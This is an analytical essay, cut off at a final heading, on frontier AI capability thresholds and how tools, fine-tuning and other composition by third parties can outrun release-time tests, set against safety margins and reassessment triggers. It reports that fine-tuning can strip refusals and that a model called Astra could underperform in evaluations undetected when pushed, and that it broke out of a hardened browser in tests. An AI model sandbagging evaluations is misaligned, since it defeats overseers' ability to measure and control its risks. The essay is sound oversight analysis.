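# Capability thresholds at release and what third parties later build from an AI model

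## How release-time thresholds work, and what happens to a model afterwards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Before a company first offers one to outsiders, it usually tests the model for a few abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. It then compares the results with levels it set in advance and chooses safeguards to match. Most leading developers have published a document describing this procedure. The titles vary (responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework), but the core is much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a set of "if-then commitments", in which the developer takes measures it has already specified if a model reaches a predefined threshold.

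After release, other firms and individuals connect the model to software tools, train it further, run it for longer or combine it with other models. What they build can sometimes do things the model could not do when its developer tested it.

### The if-then structure

A capability-threshold policy starts from a threat scenario, a specific account of how someone might use a model to cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry association's survey of practice, describes analysts working both backwards from a catastrophe to the steps where a model would help and forwards from a model's abilities to the harm they might allow.

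The developer derives a capability threshold from the scenario. The threshold describes the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the minimum capabilities a model would need for the harm to occur. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the middle of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and help counts only if it goes beyond what tools offered in 2021.

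Since no developer will have novices build weapons as a test, evaluators use proxies, such as expert-written questions about laboratory work or trials in which people attempt a safe task with and without the model. They also try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, because a poor prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores will count as evidence. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company adds expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and sometimes outside evaluations before it makes an overall judgment. The tests and the judgment together make up the release-time assessment.

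A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum separates whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether the developer may deploy it with safeguards. These safeguards include filters on requests and answers, checks on who the users are, and stronger protection of the model against theft. If they do not reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, the developer is supposed to hold the model back. Policies also tend to include a safety margin, which is a gap between measured capability and the threshold, and re-evaluation triggers, which are events or dates that require the developer to assess a released model again.

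Developers can test a harmless ability as a proxy for dangerous ones. For example, a developer might set a threshold at moving a program from an old version of a code library to a new one, a long task that takes twenty separate changes, all of which must work. In the test, the model works alone, with one attempt at each change and no way to run the program. If it gets each change right 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting all twenty right is about 12 percent (0.9^20). It therefore fails most of the time, and the developer records that it has not reached the threshold.

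METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the idea behind these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of them with explicit capability thresholds.

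By then, lawmakers had taken up the idea. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and its signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds. OpenAI (2026) wrote its governance framework in response to the EU and California rules and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

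At least one important company commitment has meanwhile become looser. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept the safeguards it already had.

### Models and systems, capability and risk

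Most policies apply their thresholds to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a program, often learned automatically from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. The learned part of a model consists of its weights (also called parameters), a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed after release. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws the boundary between model and system at the weights. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's request, is therefore part of the system, as is a database from which the system fetches documents.

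The policies consider systems as well as models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers models "and not AI systems", but its signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may integrate a model and the computing power it will have when it runs. The Code's glossary also treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. Part of OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model". Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from systems of models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone". Accounting for these systems at release is difficult because most of them do not exist yet.

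Capability is what a model or system can do, while risk is how likely and how severe the harm is. Risk also depends on who has access, which safeguards work and how well the targets can defend themselves. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the policies as using capability levels as a proxy for risk. This is practical because a developer can measure capability before release but cannot measure harm that has not happened. However, the proxy can overstate the risk from a model that has a dangerous capability but also good safeguards. It can also understate the risk from a model that lacks the capability on its own but could supply most of it to a system that has the rest.

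### Five kinds of composition

An integrator is a third party that builds a product or system on someone else's model, whether or not it changes the model. Integrators combine a released model with tools, software, further training, more computing time or other models, which is called composition. Composed capability is what the combination can do, as distinct from what the model did when its developer tested it. Much of the difference comes from affordances, which are the things a model has access to, such as tools, computing power and other systems.

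The most familiar additions to a released model are tools and scaffolds, which leave its weights unchanged. A tool might be a web browser, a search index or a program that executes code. A scaffold is the software around the model that plans steps, calls tools, keeps a memory and checks results. Some scaffolds split a large task into smaller goals and hand them to copies of the same model.

In the software example, an integrator adds a test runner, which executes the program after each change and reports what broke, and a retry loop, which sends the error report back to the model for another attempt. If the second attempt also succeeds nine times in ten, each change comes out right 99 times in 100, and all twenty come out right about 82 percent of the time. A third attempt raises that to 98 percent. These figures assume that the test runner catches every mistake and that the attempts are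 independent. Independence is a generous assumption because a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again, although the error report does give it information it lacked the first time. Either way, the system now usually passes where the model alone usually failed, with no change to the model's weights.

Further training does change the weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular purpose. It typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It can also remove a model's trained refusals. EU guidance calls an integrator that alters the model itself in this way a "downstream modifier." Some modifiers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs alongside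 the originals, so the model behaves differently but the original file stays as it was. A system can also use private data without any training by looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. The integrator in the example might raise the nine-in-ten figure itself by fine-tuning the model on its own past library migrations.

Using more inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses when it runs, also leaves the weights unchanged. An integrator can pay for longer chains of reasoning, or for many complete attempts, and keep the best one. The bare model has a 12 percent chance of finishing the migration. Ten independent attempts give a 73 percent chance that at least one is correct, and twenty give about 93 percent. This works only if something can recognise the correct attempt, which is easy when tests can check a program and much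 harder for an essay or a laboratory protocol.

Other models can fill gaps in a model's abilities. A second model, perhaps from a rival developer, might review the first one's code, or a narrow scientific model might supply designs that a general model then explains and helps to carry out. Each model keeps its own weights, and each developer may have tested its own model carefully but not the pair. Integrators can also merge the weights of two models or train one model to imitate another, and both methods produce new weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) found in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that current software records only part of this ancestry.

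Scale means running many copies of a model at once, on many tasks. The weights stay the same and no single copy becomes more capable, but together the copies do more work. A thousand copies could migrate a thousand programs overnight. For harms that depend on volume, a low success rate may be enough, since an attack that works on one target in a hundred still works on ten in a thousand. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) allows for this, noting that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

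Real products mix these freely. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Of the five kinds, only further training regularly alters the weights, so a check for changed weights would miss most of what integrators do.

### Three forms of access

How much a developer can learn about composition, and how much it can reverse, depends on the way it released the model.

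A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests and receive answers, but they never receive the weights. When the developer is the host, it can log traffic, limit how fast an account sends requests, verify users, close accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI lists automated detection, human review and investigations among its tools after launch. However, a host sees only the requests and answers that pass through its own service. In the software example, it would see code going out and error reports coming back, and it might guess that a retry loop exists. It would not see the test runner or any request that the integrator sends to a different company's model.

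A host can also change the model it serves. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no earlier version for users to go back to. A developer can use this control to repair a safeguard for everyone at once, but changes may also leave the model in service somewhat different from the one the developer assessed.

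When a developer offers a model through a cloud partner, the partner runs it in its own data centres and sells it to its own customers, so the partner usually holds the account details and usage records. What the developer learns depends on the contract and on the privacy terms the partner has given its customers. The developer can still have the model withdrawn, because it knows who holds the weights, but it needs the partner to act. A suspicious pattern of use spread over two hosts may also look ordinary to each of them.

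An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can modify it without restriction on their own machines, and the developer learns what they do only if they publish their work or someone reports it. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or recall copies already downloaded. This makes misuse harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open models less than a year behind closed ones in ability, so the gap offers only limited comfort. No single developer's records are enough to show what people build from open-weight models, which requires watching many firms and users at once, a task known as ecosystem monitoring.

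The software integrator could have used any of these routes. On a hosted service, the developer might notice the retry loop and could cut it off. With downloaded weights, the developer would probably never learn about it. The developer's test contained no error in either case. It gave the model one attempt at each change in the migration task and no way to run the code, and the model failed. The integrator then built a second system around the same weights, and that system passes. What did the release-time result establish about the second system?

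## The case for testing with a safety margin

The result showed very little about the second system, because the developer had not tested anything like it. Defenders of release-time assessment would blame the test. They would argue that the developer should have added a test runner and a retry loop before recording a result, because any programmer would expect an integrator to run the code and let the model try again. With those additions, the model would usually have passed, and the developer would have recorded that the model had reached the threshold.

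The general argument for testing with a safety margin is that a good assessment already covers what third parties will build from a model. Testers build the strongest systems that others are likely to build, measure what those systems can do, and leave a margin for whatever they missed and whatever improves later. If they do the testing and set the margin well, a threshold policy needs no separate mechanism for the capabilities of systems built from the model.

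### Why testers could stay ahead of integrators

Integrators might build an enormous number of products, but thresholds concern only a few threat scenarios, so a developer does not have to foresee every product. To judge whether someone could use its model to break into a well-defended server, for example, it has to find the strongest setup for that purpose. The parts are mostly familiar, such as a terminal, a memory and a budget for many attempts. If the best system the testers can build falls well short of the threshold, weaker ones will too.

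Testers may also get more out of a model than most attackers ever will. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. An outsider using a hosted model has to work around refusals, filters and rate limits, and cannot inspect the weights.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A developer cannot recall the weights after release, so its decision to release them depends on a prediction of what others will build. Critics who think such predictions are poor still have to make one, unless they oppose every open release of a capable model.

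### What testers are supposed to build

Google's framework comes closest to stating this view outright. When Google tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it tries to give the model suitable scaffolds, inference compute and other additions so that it also assesses "systems that will likely be produced with the model". It chooses these additions to fit specific threat scenarios, so a cyber test should include the tools an attacker would add.

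The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets a minimum standard for testing the most advanced models. Its Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which might mean adjusting the inference compute, adding scaffolds and tools, or fine-tuning the model. Their testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. They must also test the model as signatories expect others to use it, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. Signatories must give testing teams enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to fix bugs that would make the scores too low.

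A good test depends partly on how the company will release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for fine-tuning during the tests if the company plans to release the weights, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model too. Anthropic keeps its weights private, but version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to assume that thieves might obtain them. The testers therefore used models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and considered what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

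Some thresholds explicitly describe composed systems, as OpenAI's top cyber tier does. The top biological and chemical tier of OpenAI's governance framework includes a model that someone can connect to tools and equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. To determine whether a model meets this threshold, testers have to judge what would happen if someone connected it to a laboratory, because they cannot find out by questioning the model alone.

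These methods suit some kinds of composition better than others. Testers can imitate tools, scaffolds and extra inference compute directly, and can fine-tune the model on a sample of tasks. Combinations with other models are harder to test, because the most useful model to combine with may belong to a rival or may not exist yet. The effects of scale are even harder to test. The Code lists the ability to run a model many times in parallel among the possible sources of risk, but testers can learn little about a thousand copies of a system by testing one. A wider safety margin also does not help much if each copy stays below the threshold and the harm comes from the number of copies.

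### Leaving room for later gains

Even an excellent test can use only the tools available when it is run, so OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Measure 4.1 of the Code likewise requires signatories to allow for what tests miss, by including a safety margin appropriate to the risk. In setting the margin, they must consider that capabilities may improve after the assessment, that the tests may not have elicited every capability, and that people may circumvent the safeguards.

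Google's safety margin is an alert threshold, set somewhat below the critical level and meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and then draws up a response plan. Crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger the safeguards. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also adjust the threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable.

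When an assessment finds that a model has reached none of Google's capability levels, the company considers the risk acceptable for deployment because the model should lack the capabilities needed for severe harm. Google sometimes applies safeguards earlier, but its framework does not require it to. If integrators can raise such a model to one of these levels, it may have few specific protections.

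Anthropic's 2025 policy explained its margin more fully than most. Testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements. Anthropic defined such enhancements as techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. The company also left a margin in case someone modified the model enough to cross the threshold, either through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or after stealing it in the months after testing. Testers informally forecast how far results would improve before the next full round of testing. Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

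Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, keeps the outline, including capability thresholds, but few of these details. For each threshold, it recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its deployed models, with evidence on their capabilities. The policy no longer includes the elicitation standard or the headroom requirement, though a strong argument would probably need both, since few experts would accept one that ignored scaffolds. This matters less for known weapons, because Anthropic has promised to keep its stronger protections in place anyway.

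### The arithmetic of a margin

The reasoning behind all these margins fits in one line:

measured capability + (expected monthly gain × months to the next assessment) + elicitation error < threshold

Elicitation error is the amount by which the tests may have understated what the model could already do when tested. The policies above give no figures for these terms, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose testers score capability from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70. The best system they can build scores 50. They expect outsiders to add 2 points a month, plan to test again in six months, and allow 5 points for elicitation error.

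| Invented case | Sum | Against a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 50 + (2 × 6) + 5 = 67 | 3 below |
| Monthly gain doubles | 50 + (4 × 6) + 5 = 79 | 9 above |
| Gain doubles, next test after three months | 50 + (4 × 3) + 5 = 67 | 3 below |
| Elicitation error doubles | 50 + (2 × 6) + 10 = 72 | 2 above |

After subtracting the elicitation error, the testers have 15 points of room. A gain of 2.5 points a month would use up all of it in six months, so an actual gain only a quarter higher than the estimate is enough to invalidate the result.

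The same calculation can be used to set an alert threshold. At the original rate, any model that scores 53 or more needs attention now, because it could reach 70 before the next assessment. At double the rate, the alert threshold falls to 41. A company that left it at 53 would fail to flag some models that it should, so Google's promise to adjust its alert thresholds matters as much as the thresholds themselves.

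The calculation also differs between hosted and open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can add safeguards at the next assessment, so only the months until then count. With open weights, the period that counts lasts as long as people use the downloaded copies. At 2 points a month, the hypothetical model crosses the threshold after seven and a half months. An open release therefore needs a much larger margin, or some reason to expect the gains to level off.

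Simple addition also misses how small improvements at each step of a long task multiply into a large improvement overall. Suppose the threshold in the software example is finishing the migration half the time. The bare model finishes it 12 percent of the time, so a tester who looked only at the final score would think the 38-point margin was comfortable. But the model already gets each of the twenty changes right 90 percent of the time, and it needs only 96.6 percent to finish half the time (0.966^20 is about 0.5). One retry with a test runner more than closes that gap of less than 7 points.

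The terms are probably not independent either. A team that overlooked a good scaffold may also underestimate how quickly other people will find better ones. Both errors would make its estimate of the model's later capabilities too low.

### When testers cannot rule a capability out

Companies that cannot put numbers into the sum can instead reverse the burden of proof. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer treats a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show otherwise. It applies the stronger safeguards when the highest plausible total exceeds the threshold, even if its best estimate is below it and nobody has calculated either figure exactly.

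Anthropic's 2025 policy contained this rule. The company expected a long period in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. OpenAI's governance framework describes the same practice as an example of a safety margin, and OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had.

The most prominent use of the rule was in August 2026, for Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. From a few days of preliminary tests and from expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It announced the decision the next day, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its earlier models had reached only the level below. Without waiting to be certain, OpenAI restricted Astra's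 access to networks and tools, isolated its testing environments and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

The fuller tests confirmed the suspicion 25 days later. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical level "with the right tools and access". Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark that measures whether a model can write working attacks from known software flaws. Because some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards,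 and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

A numerical margin would have been little use here. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, so there was no sensible figure to use in the calculation. OpenAI could still act under the rule, and it did so several weeks before it had the evidence to be sure.

Still, Astra was a fairly easy case for the rule, because the model's own results were alarming. A policy on composition is harder to apply when a model's test results look harmless until an integrator adds something the testers did not think of, because they could not have said "we cannot rule this out" about that combination. Taken literally, the rule would also put almost every model over the threshold, since no one can exclude an unknown future tool. Somebody has to decide which possibilities are serious enough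 to count, and that judgment is much like choosing the size of a margin.

A cautious decision also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend systems against attack. If companies applied similar safeguards to many models that turned out not to need them, defenders would bear much of the burden.

Astra raises a further difficulty for margins. It meets a description that matches the top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework, so there is no higher threshold from which to measure a margin. The Code requires signatories to define at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI will need a new tier for models like Astra before later gains from composition can cross a threshold.

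### Missing numbers and unequal effort

The policies seldom give a number for the margin. The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin without specifying its size, though signatories must give details of their margins in the report they file before release. Google does not publish the distance between its alert thresholds and its critical levels, so when it moves an alert threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it has corrected an estimate or relaxed a standard.

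Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer below the threshold and set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with general requirements, partly because new research could make fixed methods outdated. It also said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support confident predictions about the precise buffer. That seems a fair reason to drop a number, but it is also a reason to doubt any developer who is confident that an unstated margin is large enough.

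*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed scoring of company policies, found that companies across the industry were weak at accounting for enhancements made after testing. It rated twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 90 percent for justifying its elicitation methods as comprehensive, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 percent, and five companies scored zero. Scores were lower for explaining how later enhancements affect a company's assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft led with 50 percent, and seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less.

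Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on quantitative thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". It is hard to set a safety margin below a threshold that has no number. Ten scored 10 percent or less on monitoring changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation, which would feed into the monthly gain.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. The scores also predate the 2026 policies, but the newer policies would not clearly score higher, because Anthropic has since removed the language that earned its 50 percent. Defenders of margins can fairly reply that the high scores show that better commitments are possible. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

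The imbalance of effort is harder to fix. Google warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect any other group to try much harder than it does and it can learn from its own progress. It has no comparable reason for confidence about biology or cyberattacks.

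The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Its rules on protecting weights from theft describe one kind of attacker as a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. If such a group obtained the weights and spent several more months on the model, it would have far more time with it than the testers had.

The number of outside teams matters, as well as the effort each one makes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 300 teams work on scaffolds independently and that each has a 1 percent chance of finding a method that beats the testers' best. The chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent (1 − 0.99^300). The developer's testers can therefore outperform almost every outside team and still miss a better method that one of them finds. Most of these teams will have harmless aims, but a better method for repairing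 software may also help someone attack it. Once a team publishes its method, others can copy it. A larger allowance for elicitation error is the right response, but the developer has to choose its size before it knows what outside teams will find.

A model may also add to the error by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to. This does not show that Astra held back in its capability tests, and its cyber results suggest it did not. But if a future model did hold back, better scaffolds might not reveal it. For such cases, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for elicitation that overcomes the behaviour or, failing that, a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

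### Which integrations are reasonably foreseeable

Testers cannot build everything that third parties might, so there must be a limit on what they should anticipate. The Code's recital on integration sets that limit at what is "reasonably foreseeable", but the glossary doesn't define the phrase.

Appendix 3.2 comes closest to setting a boundary. The expected use that testers must match includes integrations that the developer plans or is considering for the model. It also includes those that people already use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. A test runner for a coding model falls well inside this boundary. So would a second model that reviews the first one's code, if people already pair similar models this way and the developer knows it. A method that someone invents three months after release falls outside.

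This is a minimum, and the recital may cover more. On a narrow reading, an integration is foreseeable only if something like it already exists. On a broader reading, it is foreseeable if a competent engineer could have predicted it from current trends. The Code gives the broader reading some support, because signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from research trends when they identify risks. But almost any combination looks predictable after someone has built it, and a developer cannot test against a standard that becomes clear only afterwards. Under the narrow reading, testers know what to build, but the safety margin has to cover every new kind of composition.

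The condition that the developer must know of an integration also gives companies a reason not to look at what others build, since they would then have less to test. The Code partly counters this by requiring signatories to gather outside information, for example through market analyses and literature reviews, and to keep monitoring their models after release.

Foreseeability has one practical use even without a precise boundary. Under Measure 7.2, signatories must write down the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. The developer in the software example would have had to write that its result held only as long as nobody ran the code and let the model try again. Integrators would break that condition on the first day, so writing it down would have given the developer good reason to repeat the test.

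## The case for reassessing when something changes

Every release-time result depends on the conditions of the test, whether or not the developer writes them down. In the software example, the model had a single attempt at each change and could not run the code. Neither condition held once an integrator had built on the model. Supporters of reassessment argue that a developer should rely on a result only while its conditions hold, and should test again when one of them changes.

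Reassessing when something changes takes less foresight than setting a safety margin. To set a margin, the developer has to guess how quickly outsiders will improve on its test results, but with a trigger it only has to notice that they have. The hypothetical model in the last section had 15 points of room, an expected gain of 2 points a month and a second test due after six months. If outsiders add 4 points a month instead, they use up the room in less than four months, and the developer does not find out for another two. If it had promised to test again on evidence of a 10-point gain, it would do so after two and a half months, more than a month before the room ran out. At 2 points a month, it would test again after five months, so a model that improves slowly needs fewer tests.

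Writing the conditions down before release also helps. The developer does not yet know which will fail or how inconvenient a new test will be, so it will find a failure harder to explain away later.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What sets it off | In the software example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A date or an interval | Six months pass after the developer's test |
| Change to the model | New weights | The developer trains the model further on code |
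| Change in affordances | New tools or more computing power | Someone gives the model a test runner |
| Change in integration | A new role in a larger system, or new users | A software firm sells automatic migrations built on the model |
| Incident | Harm, or a near miss | A faulty migration takes a payment system offline |
| New outside evidence | Findings that cast doubt on the result | Researchers publish a scaffold that doubles the scores of similar models |

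A fixed schedule is the only trigger for reassessment that requires no knowledge of what has happened since release, so it is a useful backstop for the others. But a scheduled reassessment can come months too late, or when nothing has changed.

Changes in affordances and in integration overlap, because integration includes the whole system around the model as well as its users. A firm that builds a test runner into a commercial product changes both the model's affordances and its integration.

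### The EU Code, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides for all six kinds. Its signatories choose trigger points, which they must describe and justify in their safety framework. Under Measure 1.2, they run lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at these points throughout the model's life. The Code suggests defining the points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or affordances, but a signatory could use time and training compute alone if it could justify doing so. The signatory then widens the assessment or runs a full one, depending on the results and on what it learns from monitoring and from serious incidents.

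Before release, the signatory also files a report with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must state the conditions under which the safety justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2) and explain the signatory's assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. The AI Office can then compare those assumptions with what happens later.

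Measure 7.6 turns a failed assumption into a duty. Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. An update requires a full risk assessment, although they need not repeat the parts that are still valid. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions in the original report has come about.
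- The model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- The model's use or its integrations into AI systems have changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or have materially improved the methods for testing models.

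The examples about tools and integration apply whoever made the change, and the glossary defines use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors". An integrator's work can therefore oblige the developer to reassess. But the binding part of the measure is the general test about the justification, and the signatory initially decides whether a change was material. For example, many new chatbots might change how people use a model without affecting its developer's argument about biological weapons.

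The deadline depends on who makes the change. If the signatory deliberately changes its own model, it must finish the assessment before it offers the new version. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for reassessment, and the Code does not specify how many days that is.

A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, but only for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment. An older model can thus fall outside the six-month rule while integrators are still finding new uses for it, though the duty to respond to events still applies.

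### What the companies promise

OpenAI repeats the Code's general duty for models that fall under the AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, it will complete a risk assessment and update its report as appropriate. Its examples, which are narrower than the Code's, are further post-training, a serious incident, and a case where "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The word "use" might cover anyone's use, but the only integrations mentioned are into OpenAI's own systems. The examples do not limit the duty, but they may influence what the company's staff look for.

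OpenAI's version of the six-month rule is also weaker. The company promises to decide every six months whether an update is necessary, and considers it unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code's exception also requires unchanged affordances. If OpenAI takes "capabilities" to mean those of the model alone, it could decide that a model with the same weights but powerful new tools needs no update. Signatories of the Code must run lighter-touch tests, but OpenAI says in its framework only that it "may from time to time" do so. The framework is a public summary, so OpenAI's internal procedures may be stricter, and the framework's wording does not release the company from the Code.

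Google reassesses a model mainly when Google itself produces a later version. It fully assesses the model's capabilities before the first external release. It does so again for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It checks for such increases after each round of post-training, using the model's origin, size, types of data handled (such as text, images or sound) and scores on general benchmarks.

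An integrator that connects a Google model to new tools does not create a version of this kind, so it does not trigger these checks. Google does gather evidence after release, and its estimates of the remaining risk "may be updated" in response, but that wording does not require an update. The framework also sets no fixed interval for reassessing a released model, even though Google designed its alert thresholds to give warning before the next assessment.

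Anthropic reassesses its models on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including older ones. Each report must include capability evaluations and their results for every model covered, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together, and its policy does not require it to rerun every test.

Anthropic also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed for risk, or when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither trigger depends on what integrators build. A Risk Report describes the models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so a change made the day after that cutoff could go unreported for about seven months, until the next report. Williams and Freund think the reports are valuable for transparency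 but note that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

Anthropic's earlier rules for reassessment were more mechanical. Its policy first called for a comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements made since training. In October 2024, the company changed this to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both is a fourfold increase. Anthropic lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The current policy no longer uses this rule, but very frequent reassessment could cause the same problem elsewhere.

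### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

Two US state laws set requirements that depend on whether a developer has "substantially modified" its model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Catastrophic risk here broadly means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

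New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirement from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, as MLex reported in *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in its own framework how it decides whether a model meets that description, so the company sets the test for when its own duties apply. New York's new supervisory office can make rules to implement the law and might use that power to set a common standard.

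Both laws partly account for composition. Deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination only if the model did not materially contribute to it. A developer should therefore consider composed systems when it assesses a model for release. But when an integrator later combines the model with something new, the developer has not deployed a modified version, so it owes no new report.

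The laws also require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In New York, a developer that fails to do so can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A company's promise that it "will" reassess can therefore become enforceable, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may", since that word creates no duty.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires them to retest the model afterward.

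### Dynamic safety cases

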